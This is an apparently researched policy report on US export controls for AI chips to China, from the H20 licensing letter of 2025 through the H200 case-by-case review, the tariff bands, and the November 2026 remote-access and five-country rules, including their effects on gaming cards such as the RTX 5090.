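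IFP thought Tencent had already done something like this. Tencent's published code for Hunyuan-Large, one of its language models, mentions H20s only in the instructions for fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a finished model. But IFP also cites an independent analysis that points to H20s for the main training. IFP therefore argued that Tencent had probably broken a separate rule against using American chips in Chinese supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer partly by speed, with a threshold of 200 quadrillion single-precision (32-bit) operations per second. IFP estimated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that threshold, and calculated that training the model with fewer would have taken Tencent four to nine months.

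The calculation depends on which speed counts as single precision. IFP used 74 trillion operations per second, the H20's speed in a format called TF32 that rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. If the rule counts the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, 44 trillion, Tencent could have used about 4,500 chips without reaching the threshold and finished in two to five months, which is not unusual for a training run. The evidence suggests that Tencent trained on H20s, but the evidence that it broke the supercomputer rule is weaker than IFP made it sound.

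To close the gap, IFP proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth to the limits in 3A090 or restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that already needed a licence when sold separately. BIS had restricted separate sales of this memory to China since December 2024, but Nvidia could still ship 96 gigabytes of it with every H20. IFP also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so each H20 for China took manufacturing capacity away from chips for American buyers.

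Nvidia had defended the A800 by saying that it met the government's "clear test". The same defence fits the H20, which complied with limits BIS had published weeks before. It's a good answer to a charge of evasion, but it has little bearing on whether BIS had chosen the right limits.

The commercial argument is that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from a competitor and help it grow. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs* quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, which warned that broad controls imposed by one country "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". The obvious alternative in early 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. IFP estimated that it ran models at about 60 per cent of the H100's speed, and thought Huawei had parts for only about a million. IFP took this as proof that Huawei could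 not replace the H20. But Nvidia made only about a million H20s in all of 2024, so Huawei could have filled a good part of the gap for a year or so. After that, the effect of a ban would depend on how soon Chinese factories could make the chips and the memory themselves.

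## How was the H20 restricted, and what came after?

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. BIS had not changed entry 3A090, and the H20 was still below all of that entry's limits. The requirement came in an "is informed" letter, like those for the A100 and H100 in 2022. Three months later the US government promised to grant licences, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. Few H200s seem to have entered mainland China by December 2026, partly because the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy them.

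### The letter of April 2025

Nvidia (2025) said in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that the requirement covered the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to exports to China, Hong Kong, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them. The government said it was concerned that the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

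The government added memory bandwidth to its export controls, roughly as the Institute for Progress had proposed, but it did so in a letter to a company instead of a published limit.

The letter referred to supercomputers because US rules already required a licence for chips that an exporter knew were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The rules also let BIS inform a company that a product carries an unacceptable risk of ending up in one. From then on the company needs a licence even if it has no reason to suspect a particular buyer, so the requirement applied even to a Chinese shop that wanted sixteen H20s to run a chatbot. BIS can use this power within days and doesn't have to invite comments or publish its evidence. It has kept the power in newer rules, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a similar one for data centres.

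BIS addresses these letters to individual companies and does not publish them. In 2022 Thea Kendler would not confirm that the first ones existed. The public usually learns of a letter only when a listed company has to warn its shareholders, as Nvidia did six days after hearing from the government, and the company then describes the terms in its own words. Unlike a published limit, a letter binds only the company that receives it, and a competitor designing a similar chip cannot look up the terms.

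### The reported limits

The only numerical limits in circulation come from Intel. According to a Financial Times report, which investingLive relays from a Reuters summary, Intel told Chinese clients that it would need a licence for any chip that reached one of these figures:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

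BIS does not appear to have confirmed these limits, and they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's filing. A chip with 2,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would exceed Intel's first limit but would not "achieve" the H20's 4,000. Either the letters differed or Nvidia described its letter imprecisely.

Later products suggest that the lower figure is right. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a server card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. Nvidia probably chose that number deliberately. It also replaced the RTX 5090D, whose memory runs at 1,792 gigabytes per second, with the slower V2.

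The Financial Times report added that the H20 far exceeds the limits, which is true of its memory bandwidth, nearly three times the first limit, and of the combined figure. But it seems to stay just under the limit for input and output, since its links to other chips carry 900 gigabytes per second and its expansion slot about 128. The L20 and the L2, with memory bandwidths of 864 and 300 gigabytes per second, are well below every limit. If Intel's numbers are right, the letters restricted the H20, which has unusually fast memory, but not the more ordinary L20 and L2.

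Intel's chips for China had the same imbalance as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China* reports that Intel planned two slower versions of Gaudi 3, its AI accelerator, and cut their power consumption from 900 and 600 watts to 450. They kept 128 gigabytes of memory running at 3,700 gigabytes per second. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's chip for China, the MI308, also needed a licence.

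Nvidia told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for parts it had already agreed to buy, and its shares fell almost 7 per cent in after-hours trading. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia found other uses for some of the material. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for the MI308. Intel, whose Gaudi chips had sold poorly everywhere, does not seem to have announced a comparable loss.

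### The reversal of July 2025

In mid-July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the government had assured the company it would receive licences for the H20. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip". The United States was then in trade talks with China. The government had restricted the H20 in April because it feared the chip would be used in Chinese supercomputers, and neither the chip nor the supercomputers had changed in the three months since. Bessent's remark made it harder to present the April limits as a technical judgement of the danger, though officials may have thought the risk was real but worth accepting in exchange for something else.

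John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he thought that the H20 should be compared with the best chip China could make in large numbers, rather than with the best American chips, and that it was well ahead of the Chinese chip, especially in memory. He proposed limits that would stay just above Chinese capabilities and rise with them.

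This would solve one problem with a fixed limit, which becomes stricter over time relative to the chips on sale. It would also answer the complaint that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. But it depends on good intelligence about Chinese factories, and it doesn't limit quantity. In his letter, Moolenaar put Huawei's output of one leading chip, the Ascend 910B, at only 200,000 in 2025. If Nvidia could sell a million chips of similar quality, Chinese developers would have several times as much computing power, even though no Nvidia chip was better than a domestic one.

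### Fifteen per cent

In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. Lawyers objected because the Constitution prohibits taxes and duties on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act prohibits BIS from charging a fee to process or consider a licence application.

The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but that argument is weak if they could not get a licence otherwise. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo rather than their use of the port. A share of revenue has the same defect. But someone would have to bring a case, and the two companies best placed to do so preferred to keep selling chips. Later that month, Nvidia said that officials expected the 15 per cent but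 had published no regulation requiring it.

By then the Chinese government was the larger obstacle. In July, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged risks that the H20 could be tracked or remotely controlled, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) recounts. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. Officials also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, according to press reports that August.

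The effect on sales was severe. In April, The Information had reported H20 orders of at least $16 billion. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July, and about $50 million in H20 sales in the next. The security allegations may have been sincere, but they also suited the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Case-by-case review

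On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny a licence for such a chip. Under the rule, it considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

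The limits did not replace those in 3A090. An H200 still needs a licence, and the new numbers only determine how BIS reviews the application. To qualify, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the exports will not divert factory capacity from chips for them.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received for use in the United States.
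- The chips are not for military or weapons purposes, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment, if necessary by sampling, before it leaves the country.

The exporter must also list remote users from China and several other countries and describe the buyer's physical security. A cloud provider in China may not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed customers without BIS's permission. BIS will struggle to check such promises once the chips are in China. The supply conditions are easier to verify because they concern Nvidia's and AMD's own sales records.

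The introduction to the rule applies the 50 per cent cap to the amount of product shipped, while the regulation itself applies it to total TPP. The result is the same for identical chips. But if Nvidia made a half-speed version for China, the regulation might let it sell twice as many, provided BIS accepted that version as the same product.

If BIS applied the rule to the H20, the cap of half a chip's American sales would allow almost no exports, because Nvidia designed the H20 for China and sells almost none in the United States. The rule's summary also requires that a chip already be on sale in the United States. Oddly, these conditions would make the H20 harder to license than the H200. The rule doesn't mention the H20, whose licence requirement came from a letter, so BIS may treat it separately.

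Officials now described the purpose of the controls differently. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that allowing the H200 would strengthen national security. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped to slow China's development of its own chips by selling it good American chips, but not the best ones. That could work only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy the chips in quantity, and it had already shown with the H20 that it might not.

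### The tariff bands

On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), names no product. It applies to chips in either of two bands, and to goods that contain them:

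| | TPP | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| First band | Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 GB/s |
| Second band | Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 GB/s |

The import tariff affects chips bound for China because BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. If Nvidia sent an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would still presume denial. The chip therefore has to enter the United States first, where the importer pays the tariff. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out such refunds.

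Most chips that stay in the United States are exempt, including those for large data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and government use. To count as a "U.S. data center", a facility must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so a smaller operator would have to rely on another exemption. By design, the main payers are companies sending chips to China.

This route is legally safer than the 15 per cent arrangement because the president has statutory authority to impose tariffs on imports for national security reasons. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gives this as the reason for sending the chips through the United States. A court might still question whether a duty that falls mainly on goods bound for export is an import duty. The 25 per cent tariff applies to the chip's value at import, which may differ from the price the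 Chinese customer pays. Some press accounts call it a share of revenue required by BIS's rule, but the rule contains no such condition.

Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* identifies the H200 and the MI325X as chips covered by the tariff. The manufacturers' data sheets show how narrowly the bands fit them:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both review limits? | In a tariff band? |
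|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 NVL (plug-in card) | 13,364 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 (server version) | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 (server version) | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 GB/s | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No | No |

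The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, as do the two AMD chips, so the proclamation uses memory bandwidth to distinguish them. The plug-in version of the H200 runs more slowly, so it falls outside the first band, which may be an oversight.

BIS had set limits to match particular products before, apparently including the A100 in 2022. But that performance threshold had no upper end, so it covered every chip at least as fast as the A100. The tariff bands do have an upper end, and they exclude the B200, which is better for AI in every respect that the proclamation measures. A rule based on danger would not cover a chip with a TPP of 20,900 and exempt one with 21,200. The numbers make sense only as descriptions of two chips that Trump had decided China could buy. The review limit of 21,000 seems to have a similar origin, since the MI325X is only 0.4 per cent below it.

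Unlike a rule that names products, a rule that defines them by numerical specifications can't be avoided by renaming a product, but a manufacturer can still avoid it by changing the product slightly. AMD would have to slow the MI325X by only 0.6 per cent to leave the second band, and the chip would still be below the review limits. BIS could respond by refusing the licence, and it requires applicants to explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch. The outcome would then depend on an official's judgement about AMD's motives.

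In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the draft also used a product as its threshold, covering processors with capabilities equal to or higher than the H20's. Nvidia's L40 has a higher TPP than the H20 but less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth, so whether the draft covered the L40 depends on which capability counts.

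### How many H200s reached China

The Commerce Department approved far more chips than Nvidia and AMD delivered. By 11 May, it had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). The count combines H200s and MI325Xs and includes sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. If all were H200s, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of almost six million H20s.

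Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD, the carmaker, for 4,000. The Pentagon has listed all four as companies with ties to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called their share of the approved chips, more than 30 per cent, "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review. The criticism is somewhat weaker because only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, withdrawn them, and listed them again in June. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, so BIS did not grant every request in full.

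Beijing's position changed several times. In January, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to a Reuters report cited by The Star. Reuters also reported that month that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand. By May, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget attributes the delay to guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly worried that someone might tamper with the chips during the detour through the United States that made the 25 per cent payment possible.

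The first official statement on actual exports came on 14 July 2026, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) specifies that he was including Hong Kong. Kessler gave no public number. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status.

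H200 deliveries picked up over the summer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland. BIS presumes denial if a Chinese company wants to install the chips in a third country. Installing them in Hong Kong satisfies both governments' rules, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and Beijing does not count it as part of the mainland.

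That may explain why about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November. The figure comes from a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

Nvidia's accounts make the larger number, 600,000 H200s, hard to believe, at least as a count of completed sales. The company reported 2.4 billion dollars of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At about 27,000 dollars per chip, a price reported for Chinese buyers early in the year, that is roughly 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would have brought in some 16 billion dollars. Nvidia might still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, but it described its shipments under the programme as "limited", which hardly fits 600,000 chips either. Even 89,000 may be too high, because Nvidia's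 sales figure covers all licensed Hopper chips, as Financial Express notes, and the H20 is also a Hopper chip.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was "no longer shipping" BIS-licensed Hopper products to China and forecast no such sales. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January policy was still in force, and Bessent said that month that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", so the decision seems to have been Nvidia's own.

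The day before Kress spoke, BIS had released a rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that providers already above this limit had 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

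BIS was again using a number to describe a danger, since the limit applies to any mixture of controlled chips and has no upper end. But the limit counts only arithmetic performance, so an H200 uses up no more of the allowance than an H100, although its memory is 43 per cent faster. The National Law Review lists only items in 3A090 and related entries as covered, so a data centre fitted only with H20s would apparently fall outside the rule.

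## How have later rules reached gaming cards and the people who buy them?

BIS has not changed the TPP limit that brought the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 into entry 3A090, but later measures have changed where people can buy such cards. In August 2025 Nvidia reduced the memory in its Chinese version of the RTX 5090, and China reportedly banned imports of that version in May 2026. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for 3A090 chips in five more countries. It also limited how much computing power foreign data centres can provide to Chinese companies, and the RTX 5090 counts towards that limit.

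### The RTX 5090D V2

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D V2 in China seven months after the first RTX 5090D, at the same price of 16,499 yuan. The new card has the same published processor speed but a quarter less memory.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| General arithmetic units | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
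| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |

Intel reportedly gave its Chinese clients two limits after the government's letters of April 2025, 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory and 1,700 for memory and input and output combined. The first RTX 5090D has 16 memory chips, each of which holds 2 gigabytes and delivers 112 gigabytes per second. Together they deliver 1,792, which exceeds both limits. The V2 has 12 of these chips, which deliver 1,344, and its expansion slot adds only about 128, so it stays under both. A thirteenth chip would have raised its memory bandwidth to 1,456, above the first limit.

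Nvidia does not seem to have said publicly that it made the V2 to meet the reported export limits. The V2 does fit those limits, which is good evidence, but the evidence is partly circular because BIS has not confirmed the limits and one reason to believe them is that Nvidia's later products stay below them. Nvidia's description of its letter implied a much higher limit, which the first RTX 5090D did not come near. Nvidia may also have wanted to save the cost of four memory chips, but it is unlikely to have redesigned a seven-month-old flagship for one country just for that, so the export limits are the more likely explanation.

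If so, the letters restricted gaming cards in a way that the 2023 rule did not. A gaming card with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from 3A090 whatever its performance density, but the reported bandwidth limits have no such exemption. The V2 has 29 per cent less TPP than the RTX 5090 because of the 2023 rule, and 25 per cent less memory bandwidth because of the reported limits.

### The RTX Pro 6000D

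Nvidia's new server card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, came even closer to the reported limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398. Because Nvidia sells it for data centres, it also has to pass the stricter test in 3A090. If it uses the same 750-square-millimetre die as the RTX 5090, its TPP has to stay below 2,400, since the density limit of 3.2 and the separate TPP limit both work out to 2,400 for a die this size. Nvidia can sell the same die in China on a gaming card with nearly twice that TPP.

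In September 2025 Reuters reported that demand for the Pro 6000D in China was weak, partly because it cost around 50,000 yuan and performed worse than an RTX 5090, which smugglers offered for less than half as much. The Financial Times reported the same month that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the Pro 6000D.

### China's ban on the V2

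According to press reports, China also banned imports of the V2 starting 15 May 2026. These reports are weaker evidence than a published customs notice, but the absence of a notice would not be strong evidence against a ban, because the instructions against buying the Pro 6000D and the H200 also became known through the press.

The most likely motive, and one that fits those earlier decisions, is that the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese AI chips. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory and twice the H20's TPP is useful to a small AI company, even if it is sold for gaming. Security is another possible reason, since Chinese officials had already alleged that the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. Neither explanation is certain, and both are harder to apply to people who only play games. No Chinese manufacturer makes a gaming card of similar speed for them to buy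 instead.

If the reports are right, a Chinese gamer can no longer lawfully get a newly imported card based on the RTX 5090's chip unless the US or Chinese government makes an exception. The full RTX 5090 needs permission from BIS. The V2 does not, but it cannot pass Chinese customs.

### A licence for the ordinary RTX 5090?

The ordinary RTX 5090's specifications easily qualify it for the case-by-case licence review that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2026. Its total processing performance and memory bandwidth are each less than a third of the policy's limits. BIS says the policy covers the H200 and its equivalents "as well as less advanced chips", provided they were already on sale in the United States, where the RTX 5090 had been sold for a year. The card also falls outside both bands of the 25 per cent tariff, so an importer sending it through the United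 States would not owe that charge.

The other conditions suit server chips much better than gaming cards. An exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders. That would be hard to certify for the RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched at 1,999 dollars and which usually cost more than 7,000 dollars by October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026). An American laboratory also has to test each shipment before it leaves the country, but Nvidia's partners assemble most gaming cards in Asia. The exporter also has to vouch for the buyer's security and screening of remote users, which a distributor supplying several hundred shops cannot realistically do.

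A single company that wanted a few thousand RTX 5090s for its own data centre would find the conditions easier to meet. BIS would then be licensing a gaming card for the use that worries it most, and the licence would not help gamers. No such licence is publicly known. The approvals that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released were for H200s and MI325Xs, and in October TechSpot still described the standard RTX 5090 as restricted from export to mainland China.

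### The AI Diffusion Rule and "mainstream gaming PCs"

A year before that policy, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for upper-tier chips from a list of countries to almost the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, attacked the rule the day it came out, writing that it would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware".

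Finkle was right that the requirement included gaming hardware, because the rule relied on entry 3A090, and 3A090.a covers the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. The word "mainstream" is harder to defend, because every slower Nvidia gaming card is outside the entry. Around that time, only about 1% of the computers in Valve's survey of users of its online game shop, Steam, had an RTX 4090, and the RTX 5090 had not gone on sale.

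The exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance, makes the claim weaker still. Without a licence, one recipient could have received chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, unless it was based or headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That comes to:

- 1,699 H100s
- 4,012 RTX 5090s
- about 5,100 RTX 4090s

A family buying a gaming PC, or a shop importing a few hundred cards, would have been far below the limit. A national distributor might have exceeded it, but could perhaps have used a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which BIS had split off from Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in 2024. Unlike NAC, ACA does not require the seller to notify BIS, according to a US Census Bureau notice to exporters, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*. ACA covers gaming cards in 3A090.a, though not for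 Chinese buyers.

Nvidia's statement was therefore accurate about the reach of the licence requirement but misleading about its likely effect on gamers. The company could more reasonably have complained about paperwork, because a seller using the small-order exception would have had to track each recipient's purchases in TPP, a unit computer shops had never needed to use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) made the Diffusion Rule effective on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so these provisions were never tested in practice. The worldwide requirement still stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and exporters had to work out which parts mattered. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*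 explains that the promise not to enforce applied only to requirements based on destination. A company still needed permission to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world for a buyer headquartered in China, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. A shop in Germany could import RTX 5090s as before, but the promise did not cover the German subsidiary of a Chinese company.

### Licences for five more countries

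The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and replaced the worldwide requirement with a narrower one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restores the 2023 list of countries and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers chips sent to these five countries unusually likely to be diverted. About 600 million people live in the five. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House.

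*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, discusses data centres and remote computing but does not mention games. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now requires in place of "artificial intelligence".) The rule still covers some gaming cards because its licence requirement uses the old list entries. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the rule's data-centre control, these include 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" items. A ".z" item is a product that another entry already covers, often because of its encryption, but that contains a chip or computer fast enough for 3A090 or 4A090. A finished graphics card or gaming PC can fall into one of these categories. The licence requirement therefore applies to the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 in all five countries,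 but not to the RTX 5080 or anything slower.

An exporter may still not need a licence if an exception applies. The obvious one is ACA, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it is available. The National Law Review reports that most exceptions are unavailable for the five countries, but that one for chip manufacturing and "several other specified exceptions", which it does not name, remain in some circumstances.

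There is some reason to think ACA is one of the remaining exceptions. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) revised the general restrictions, exporters of these chips have been able to use only a short list of exceptions, which includes NAC and ACA. "Most exceptions are unavailable, several remain" is a fair description of that list. BIS also had no evident wish to keep gaming cards from buyers in Brazil, and it had kept the cards out of the ordinary licence process in every country where it restricted them in 2023.

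But being on the list is not enough, because ACA also limits the destinations where exporters can use it, and BIS wrote those limits for the countries it controlled in 2023. If BIS did not extend ACA to the five new countries, a shop in Jakarta would need a licence for a card that a shop in Hanoi could import without one. The transition terms show that BIS expected some exporters to lose an exception. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that shipments already in transit could continue under an exception "for which they were previously eligible" if they arrived within 30 days. It seems more likely than not that ordinary sales of gaming cards can continue, but a distributor with a large order should check with BIS before relying on that.

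The separate exclusion for American companies is of little use to gamers. It applies if the recipient or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there, and the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity and the people or companies involved. A film studio in Singapore owned by an American company could get RTX 5090s this way, but a Singaporean buying one for a home computer could not.

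Without an exception, the requirement would also cover used cards. It applies to transfers "to or within" the five countries, and the export regulations define a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user. Under a literal reading, a student in São Paulo would need a US licence to sell an old RTX 4090 to a neighbour. BIS is very unlikely to pursue such a sale, but a dealer that buys hundreds of used cards faces a greater risk of enforcement.

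Where a licence is needed, BIS decides case by case. The National Law Review lists three factors: the effect on US national security, the quality of the destination country's export controls, and that country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. The last two depend on the government rather than the buyer, so a Malaysian retailer with perfect records could lose an application because BIS was dissatisfied with Malaysia's export controls or cooperation.

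Nvidia first reacted by telling manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story republished as CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and an executive at a cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution". The story does not mention gaming cards, which reach shops through other companies, so it is not evidence that Nvidia has stopped supplying them.

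### Twelve million TPP

The rule's other main control is the worldwide limit of 12 million "aggregate TPP" for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre above the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the operator calculates aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of the specified chips or products in the group.

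| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| Nvidia H100 (server version) | 15,832 | 757 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,789 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,270 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | Not counted |

The RTX 5080 does not count because it is in neither tier of 3A090. A data centre could apparently rent 10,000 of them to a Chinese company, with a combined TPP of 36 million, and stay outside this control. If it rented out RTX 5090s instead, it would need a licence once it reached 1,790 cards. At 7,000 dollars each, 1,790 cards would cost about 12.5 million dollars, a modest sum for a data centre.

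ACA would not help here, even if it still covers shops in the five countries, because the new control permits no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, according to the National Law Review. A gaming card that can be shipped to a shop without paperwork may therefore need a licence to go to a server room. In 2023 BIS considered whether a manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centres. The new control depends on where the chip is going and who will use it, so marketing a chip for gaming does not exempt it once it is in 3A090.

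Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unresolved whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to separate customers. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, rents 1,000 RTX 5090s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to 6.7 million TPP, which is within the limit, but together they have 13.4 million. Splitting the cards between two buildings may not keep the operator within the limit, because it also applies across "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

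Some online marketplaces let people rent out their gaming PCs by the hour. A thousand of these PCs in separate homes would probably not be linked data centres under that definition, because each serves its own customer and none replicates another's data. A marketplace that combined them into one large system for a single customer would come closer to meeting the definition, but BIS would first have to treat each home as a data centre.

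The only general exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman. A Chinese company that streams games to players from a data centre in Singapore would therefore not qualify if it rented 2,000 RTX 5090s, even if it used them only for games. The limit is based on what the chips could do, although the rule is meant to stop the training and running of advanced AI models.

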